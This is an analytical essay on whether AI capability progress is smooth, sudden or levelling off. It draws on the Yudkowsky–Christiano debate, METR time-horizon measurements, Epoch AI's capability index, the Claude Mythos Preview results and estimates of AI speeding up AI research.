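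He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already put a similar effort into the same problem and made little progress. In that case, he might have given a new project of that size only a 10% to 20% chance of a big advance. He would have been "actually for real surprised" if the Atari method had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work, because much larger and better-funded teams were working on robots.

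In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that even one important AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view if the stakes were high enough. Those stakes could be well short of transformative AI. He would also be surprised by research that produced far more value than it cost, though not by a tenfold return in a case chosen because it succeeded.

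Such a test works only if people agree beforehand on what counts as a field. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers took it up, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was more crowded. After any surprise, a defender of smooth progress can define the field narrowly around the winning idea and call it uncrowded. Christiano accepted that both the crowding and the stakes need to be quantified.

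In the September exchange with Yudkowsky, he also suggested that revenue from Codex, then OpenAI's new coding model, might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Anthropic's revenue has at times grown tenfold in a year. The comparison is inexact because that revenue comes from more than coding, but it suggests that annual doubling is much too slow as a guide to the industry. Steady growth at the faster rate would still be smooth.

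A result from 2026 is harder to classify. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain points of a mathematical function all lie on one line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. In August, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude raised this to more than 66%, after a staff member with no mathematical training asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. Pure mathematics attracts little commercial investment, so a jump there is consistent with Christiano's rule. But the jump came from a general-purpose model, built in one of the world's most crowded and expensive fields. Even if competition makes such models improve steadily overall, they can still produce sudden advances in fields with little competition.

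## Why might AI capability jump or stall?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to the case for smooth progress is that a trend can hold for years without revealing what the next model will be able to do. He accepts that some measures rise steadily, and he even expects world output to stay on trend until very late. But he argues that people who like smooth graphs can always find some, and that nobody knows which point on them corresponds to an ability that matters. He also thinks a few key ideas can matter more than many small ones. If so, progress could jump when such an idea arrives and stall until the next one.

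### Smooth trends and new abilities

The main example in Yudkowsky's 2021 debate with Paul Christiano was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers often score such models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. On one standard collection of text, GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead of the perplexity trend, a fairly modest jump. But GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, and nobody in the discussion could point to a forecast that this would happen at GPT-3's size. One participant complained that someone extending the perplexity trend could not say at what perplexity a model would write useful programs or break into computers.

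Yudkowsky thinks that in technology generally, an early system can contain 95% of a later one's technology and have much less than 10% of its effect. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor was almost complete an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, but until then every chain reaction in it died out.

He also doubts that investors will converge on the right idea. Before AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team with similar resources was building a Go program like it. If the key idea in AI is slightly different from the ones investors are funding, one developer could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Christiano's argument that worse versions come first would then fail, because nobody would have been trying to build them.

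Christiano replied that anyone who expects frequent jumps should be able to name some in advance. He offered to bet on revenue, benchmarks or almost anything else, and objected that Yudkowsky cited past surprises as support without having made forecasts that could fail. Another participant found it suspicious that the quantities said to jump always seemed to be hard to measure. Human ratings of one Google chatbot, by contrast, had improved in step with its perplexity. Christiano added that by the time an invention such as the aeroplane is good enough to matter, its field is usually turning into an ordinary industry.

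This reply works well against Yudkowsky's claim to a good track record, but less well against his claim that nobody can tell when new abilities will appear, because his own failure to predict them is consistent with that claim.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their numerical forecasts differed. In early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results. OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as the students, without internet access, and used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

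Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky about twice as much weight as Christiano, a method Christiano had suggested beforehand. But the result is weak evidence of a jump, because fast, steady improvement would have led to the same medal. Gold is also a threshold, usually five of the six problems. Three are usually enough for bronze, and Christiano had put the chance of a bronze or silver at roughly 20%, so solving one or two more problems could turn an expected result into a startling one.

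### Do abilities appear suddenly, or do tests make them look sudden?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the largest got most of the sums right.

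The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Many tests give credit only when the entire answer is right, so a model that gets three digits out of four scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

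Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and its errors are independent. If its chance of success at each step is p, its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the model would have a 50% chance of finishing.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
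| 97% | 74% | 23 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

Between the first and third rows, success per step rises by 17 percentage points and success on the whole task rises by 63 points. On longer tasks, a smaller gain per step can produce a jump this large. A model that succeeds at 97% of steps would finish a hundred-step task only about 5% of the time, but at 99.9% it would finish about 90% of the time.

The last column also helps explain why time horizons can grow exponentially while accuracy barely seems to change. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step halves its error rate, so it can handle tasks twice as long.

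The jumps still matter despite Schaeffer and colleagues' reply. A company that wants an AI to run its payroll has little use for one that gets nine steps out of ten right, so all-or-nothing scoring may be closer to what the customer cares about. Partial credit does offer some warning. Someone who had measured success per step could have seen the jump coming, provided they knew what the steps were and success per step kept rising smoothly.

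Real tasks also don't match the calculation exactly. A model that corrects its own mistakes will succeed more often than p¹⁰, while one early misunderstanding can ruin every later step.

Capability can also seem to jump when a new model is much larger than the last. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Even if an ability improves smoothly as models grow, a developer that skips most of the intermediate sizes can produce a large improvement in a single release, which the public would experience as a jump. A participant in the 2021 discussion thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic.

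The summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged". The leading systems at the time could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Jaggedness is a difference between tasks at one moment, so it isn't evidence that any ability appeared suddenly. It does mean that a steadily rising average score can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically, and they gave shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown.

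### How much progress comes from a few big ideas?

Scoring can't explain every jump. If a few discoveries account for most of the improvement in AI methods, progress could be irregular however it is scored, even if there are also many small improvements.

Researchers measure improvement in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. One estimate put the gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern model, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold because some improvements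 overlapped.

This left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then compared two whole designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM is older and reads text one word at a time. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it underlies nearly all of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

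For the training runs of 2023, their extrapolation attributes a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A further 3.7 comes from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, and 2.6 from everything else they counted. Together these make about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

transformer's share = log 352 ÷ log 3,360 ≈ 72%

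With the better balance of size and text, the share rises to 88%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods have progressed less smoothly than exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes.

An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), gave the transformer a much smaller role. It used published results from 103 transformers and 127 other models, and estimated the benefit at a factor of 7. That was about 20% of the total gain over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The paper notes that this estimate could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute effectively, which the later experiments suggest they did.

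The 72% figure is fairly uncertain, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in measuring how LSTMs improve with scale into a large one. The study also covers innovations only through 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

Even if the figure is right, capability need not have jumped in 2017, because much of the transformer's benefit came later, as developers trained larger models. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with them. In the terms used earlier, the transformer brought a slope change as well as a level jump. Christiano made a similar point in 2021, guessing that adding transformers to the graphs would not make them jump much. Progress can therefore be fairly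 smooth even with a few big ideas, as long as spending keeps rising.

That condition makes a stall easier to imagine, because much of what looks like progress in methods would stop if spending stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficiency technique. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline would report exponential progress in methods even though nobody had invented anything new.

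The same findings give some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about crowding. An idea whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment. Thousands of researchers could try it and move on, and the first developer to test it with a large budget would be surprised by how well it worked. But only a few companies can afford such tests, and they all have strong reasons to run them.

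### Progress as a series of S-curves

One participant in the 2021 debate described progress as a stack of S-curves. Each new technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if another technique takes over in time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's time horizons. They divide capability into what a language model can do without reasoning and what reasoning adds:

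h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

R = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, B is base capability and R is reasoning capability, which is zero for models that don't reason. As before, σ is an S-curve, this time running from 0 to 1. The other Greek letters are constants estimated from the data.

The important assumption is that reasoning multiplies base capability instead of adding to it. For example, if γ₂ were 9, fully developed reasoning would make every base model's horizon ten times longer. Ge and colleagues think this is realistic because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better.

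Multiplying S-curves can produce growth that looks exponential for a long time, because one component speeds up as another slows down. In a simplified version where the components' midpoints are evenly spaced, Ge and colleagues prove that growth is exponential before the first midpoint and that capability levels off after the last. In between, their approximation implies that the growth rate falls by about the same amount each time a component passes its midpoint. With five components, the rate would fall roughly from 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Growth in this version therefore slows long before it stops, unless new components keep arriving.

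The researchers fitted the full model to 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. An S-curve grows fastest in absolute terms at its midpoint, or inflection point. They estimate that base capability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning will reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months, until about July 2026 and then flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve to the same horizons, and its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

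Ge and colleagues report that these curves fit the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for the exponential. But this measure favours curves that match the most recent models. A 20% miss on a two-hour horizon counts 14,400 times as much as a 20% miss on a one-minute horizon, whereas METR's method uses logarithms and so weights them equally. The two-part model also has more adjustable constants, and the researchers tested all the curves on the data they had used to fit them. They acknowledge these problems and say they only want to show that a plateau is plausible.

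### Did the plateau arrive?

No plateau had appeared by late 2026, and the single S-curve has matched the results worst. Its midpoint was June 2025, when horizons would have been at half their ceiling, so they could at most double after that. GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR was then using, which implies a ceiling below five hours. METR's estimates for leading models have since passed 16 hours, though it considers estimates in that range unreliable. METR also changed its set of tasks in between, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

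The two-part model is harder to reject. It was too pessimistic even before the expected plateau, because horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023 instead of every seven months. But its plateau prediction applies only after reasoning passes its midpoint, on 6 June 2026. From then on, further gains in reasoning and in base capability should each multiply the horizon by less than two, so total growth should be less than fourfold. At the recent rate, horizons would not reach that limit until late February 2027. If base capability has already levelled off, the limit is twofold, and horizons would have passed it in mid-October 2026.

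METR's estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter, so other results matter too. In August 2026, a month after the two forecasts diverge, an unreleased version of Claude produced the advance on the Riemann hypothesis described in the previous section. One mathematical result doesn't establish a trend or directly measure time horizons, but it would be unexpected if reasoning ability were levelling off.

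A defender of the model could answer that another breakthrough has started a new S-curve. Ge and colleagues explicitly allow for this and leave it to others to judge how likely breakthroughs are, but they give no rule for recognising one. Training methods, larger teams of AI agents and better data could each count as a new component, and with enough components the model can fit almost any history. The model would be easier to test if its defenders named the next component and estimated its midpoint before the results came in.

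The model's account of 2024 is still a useful warning against assuming that a stall will last. Many researchers thought that language models were levelling off that year, but progress picked up again after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September. Anyone who had planned for a lasting plateau would have been wrong within months, even if the older methods were reaching their limits.

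## What do measurements of AI models show so far?

The clearest change in the public measurements came with the first reasoning models, in late 2024. In the April 2026 study mentioned in the first section, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by comparing how well eight curves predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures.

### Testing for an acceleration

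The four measures were the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling counts as a straight line.

The simplest of the eight curves was a single straight line. One alternative had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and another allowed one break in the line at the best-fitting date. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a curve that accelerates very gradually to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. None was an S-curve, so a slowdown could appear only as a flatter second line.

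A flexible curve can fit past results well but predict future ones poorly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data and measured how far its predictions missed over the following six months. It then added one more result, refitted the curves, and repeated the process to the end of the data. For time horizons, the first round used only models released before January 2024. This test is stricter than the one Ge and colleagues used for their S-curves.

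Across the three measures on which progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best. They show the level jump and the two- to threefold faster trend mentioned earlier. This held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But on any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves fit about as well, so the study could not determine a growth rate.

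It could not isolate the cause of the faster trend either. Within the same few months, developers began using much more compute to run models and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If the faster trend came from shifting compute into reinforcement learning, it might fade once developers have shifted most of the compute they can.

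On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits. Another is that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

The first explanation would be a problem for the other three measures, because they focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers can use millions of these problems for reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but it can't check a business plan that way. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with no automatic check.

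### METR's time horizons

METR's series began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The models' 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period, but METR still found that a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola.

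By that August, the pace had picked up further. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Horizons had not reached eight hours, despite reasonable arguments that these changes would get them there by then.

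In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times:

| Task suite | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (170 tasks) | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Version 1.1 (228 tasks) | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

In both versions, growth looks faster when measured from a later starting date, as one would expect if progress had sped up. The choice of starting date makes a large difference. Horizons grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year if they double every 196 days, and by a factor of about 17 if they double every 89 days.

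The new tasks also changed the trend, even though the models were the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It re-tested only 14 of 33 models and none from before 2023, so the identical figures in the first column don't show that the two suites would give the same results for the early years.

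The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and others have none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error has little effect on the doubling time because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between any two models' horizons unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the trend would look too slow.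 ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

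This makes the recent speed-up more impressive. On METR's figures, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost two years later, mostly on the easy part of the scale. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, all on the harder part.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that exponential growth is almost built into the method. Suppose a suite has tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Each further task a model solves roughly doubles its horizon, so solving one more every few months produces exponential growth. This is a good reason not to read much into the exponential shape, but it doesn't explain why models kept solving harder tasks at a regular pace, or why the pace picked up.

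### The ceiling on measurement

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending METR's 131-day doubling trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 8 hours. The interval therefore runs from slightly behind the trend to about thirteen months ahead of it, so a fairly large jump could have gone undetected.

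Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve and tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that its fitted curve is highly sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. If a strong model fails a few of them, the curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to roughly 7 hours, which would put it slightly behind the trend.

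When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added its warning about estimates above 16 hours. A nearly saturated test can rank the best models only by the few tasks they fail, and some of those tasks may be faulty. The warning doesn't mean that progress had stopped or that Mythos Preview was only slightly better than earlier models.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

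On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that abilities useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

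That is close to the top of what Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January. She extended the existing trend and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative. The comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks since her January forecast.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days in the table. This doesn't suggest that progress slowed in 2026, but it's weak evidence that progress accelerated further. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has extended the scale without making the top of it much more precise.

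The new suite also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have improved at these tasks, however. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated the best models "clearly below the bar". The share of designs that METR would use could therefore stay at zero while their quality rises, then climb quickly once typical designs are good enough, as happens when arithmetic is scored all-or-nothing. There are too few tasks, and the ratings are too coarse, to tell yet how fast judgment is improving.

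Results from other kinds of work are similar. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own operations, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

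METR found similar exponential growth in several fields besides software, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A single time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast models are improving at well-specified technical work, but a poor guide to what they can do in other kinds of work.

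### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company has its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which uses internal tests as well as public ones and is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's scores. A line through eight leading Anthropic models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line:

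5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months of progress

That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it was a big step for AI. Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead of it. Anthropic considered that within the margin of error.

Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so although it looks like a return to normal after an outlier, it doesn't show that the best available capability fell back. It suggests that whatever improved Mythos Preview had not yet reached the Opus series. Mythos Preview also had almost no time to help build Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later.

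Mythos Preview also led on an outside measure, Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart list it at 165, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March and 162 for GPT-5.5 in April, though some of these scores depend on only a few tests. AECI might have exaggerated the gain if Anthropic had optimised the model for its own internal tests, but the outside result means that can't be the whole explanation.

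Size is a more convincing explanation. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of model, larger than Opus. If so, Anthropic had been improving models of one size and then moved to a larger one, while the smaller series stayed on its earlier trend. This would be a level jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It would give no reason to expect faster progress afterwards, unless Anthropic began moving to larger models more often.

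The timing of the announcement may also have contributed. A model with the same score would have been exactly on the line if Anthropic had announced it in early September. Developers usually test a finished model before they announce it, and Anthropic announced this one as a preview without releasing it to the public. But an early announcement would explain the whole gap only if it came five months earlier in the model's development than usual, which seems like a lot when Anthropic's previous leading model was only two months old.

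The remaining possibility is that a faster trend had begun. Anthropic tried to estimate its rate, but the result depended heavily on where it placed the break between the old trend and the new one. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times) with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.3 times) with the break at Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from the second estimate would be rash, because it depends almost entirely on a single model released two months after the previous one.

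Later results favour the lower figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal information, estimated in November that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mythos Preview was therefore probably a larger model on top of a moderately faster trend, at least for Anthropic, rather than just an outlier. In cybersecurity, however, the record rose by only about six points in the six months after Mythos Preview, from 165 to 171, which looks more like a one-time jump followed by ordinary progress.

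METR's time horizons were little help here, because Mythos Preview was in the range METR considered unreliable and METR's page listed Opus 4.7 among the models it had not measured.

### The public index through autumn 2026

Epoch AI's index covers every major developer and shows steadier progress. Its scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, a gain of 20 points in a little under fourteen months. Mantell and Stewart report that by 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the record at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168. The record was therefore 19 points above GPT-5's score after at most fourteen and a half months.

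If the record had started rising 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, it would have reached about 188, so the acceleration inside Anthropic doesn't seem to appear in the public index. The difference may be partly because AECI includes tests that outsiders can't see, or because Anthropic gained ground on its competitors. Public benchmarks may also be too easy to measure all of the newest models' improvement.

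Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had become the top models by November. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Small changes in the index don't mean much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while the October figures were 169 and 166. The three-point revision to GPT-6 Astra's score equals more than two months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method, which Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty.

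Individual companies can also change abruptly while the overall record rises smoothly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. Nine points in about six weeks would be more than half a year's progress for the field as a whole. But Flash is Google's smaller, cheaper line, and Google was catching up with existing models, so the overall record didn't change. Because several companies take turns in the lead, a delay at one does little to slow the record.

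Progress on individual tasks varies even more. In six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

### Which shapes remain possible?

The public data rule out a plateau in well-specified technical work up to the autumn of 2026. A single unchanged trend since 2023 is also unlikely, because faster curves fit the data better on three of Epoch AI's four measures. None of these broad measures shows a jump of several years. The largest well-documented jump, from Mythos Preview, was equivalent to about five months of progress.

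It is much harder to tell whether the faster trend is a straight line or is still bending upwards. Suppose the ECI rises by a constant 15 points a year in one scenario, while in another it starts at that pace but the pace increases by 20% a year. The two scenarios differ by about a third of a point after six months and about 1.5 points after a year. The gap takes almost a year and a half to reach three points, which is how much GPT-6 Astra's score changed after publication. After three years, the gap is 15 points, or a year of progress at the original rate.

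The earlier doubts about the spacing of the ECI may apply to every scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of a thermometer, so claims of a "big leap" or a "small increment" have no clear meaning. If a one-point gain at 165 represents more real improvement than a one-point gain at 135, progress could be accelerating even though the index rises in a straight line. The objection also applies to the five-month figure for Mythos Preview, because that figure assumes the old line would have stayed straight on the AECI scale.

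Comparisons that rely only on how models rank avoid this problem. For example, according to Mantell and Stewart, their colleagues Lee and Barry found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was about as good at cybersecurity in October as the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that gap. Researchers could measure future jumps the same way, by counting the months until a competitor matches the new model, but they would have to wait for the competitor to catch up before they had a result.

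## Could AI that does AI research make progress suddenly faster?

AI developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If that work produces better models, which then do more of the research, each improvement could come sooner than the last. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it thinks AI is now the main reason. But this feedback loop can also fade, and even a strong one doesn't necessarily cause a sudden jump.

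### How the research loop works

A developer trains a model and runs many copies of it to help find better training methods. A model built with those methods can do more kinds of research tasks, or do the same tasks with less computing power. The same chips then supply more research labour, and the cycle repeats.

But ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. For example, a developer can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and the next gain usually takes more work. Progress speeds up only if AI research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

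Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of that total takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast, so

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2 ÷ 2^r

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the outcome depends entirely on r:

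| r | Months for successive doublings of research | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Fades |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Holds steady |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Accelerates |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Accelerates faster |

If r is 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. That is impossible, so some limit the formula leaves out would have to stop the doublings.

A shortage of chips for experiments could be such a limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and more AI labour doesn't give them more chips to test them on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple rule in which labour and experiments matter equally:

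research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With experiment compute fixed, quadrupling labour only doubles research output. In the loop above, this rule would raise the value of r needed for acceleration from 1 to 2. The threshold would be lower if better methods also let researchers learn more from each experiment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment from Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and AI use, but did not try the models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

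Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Over a year, 1.3 times would add about four months of progress at the earlier pace, and 3 times would add two years.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 with other developers' models included. METR suggested that the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress,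 or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

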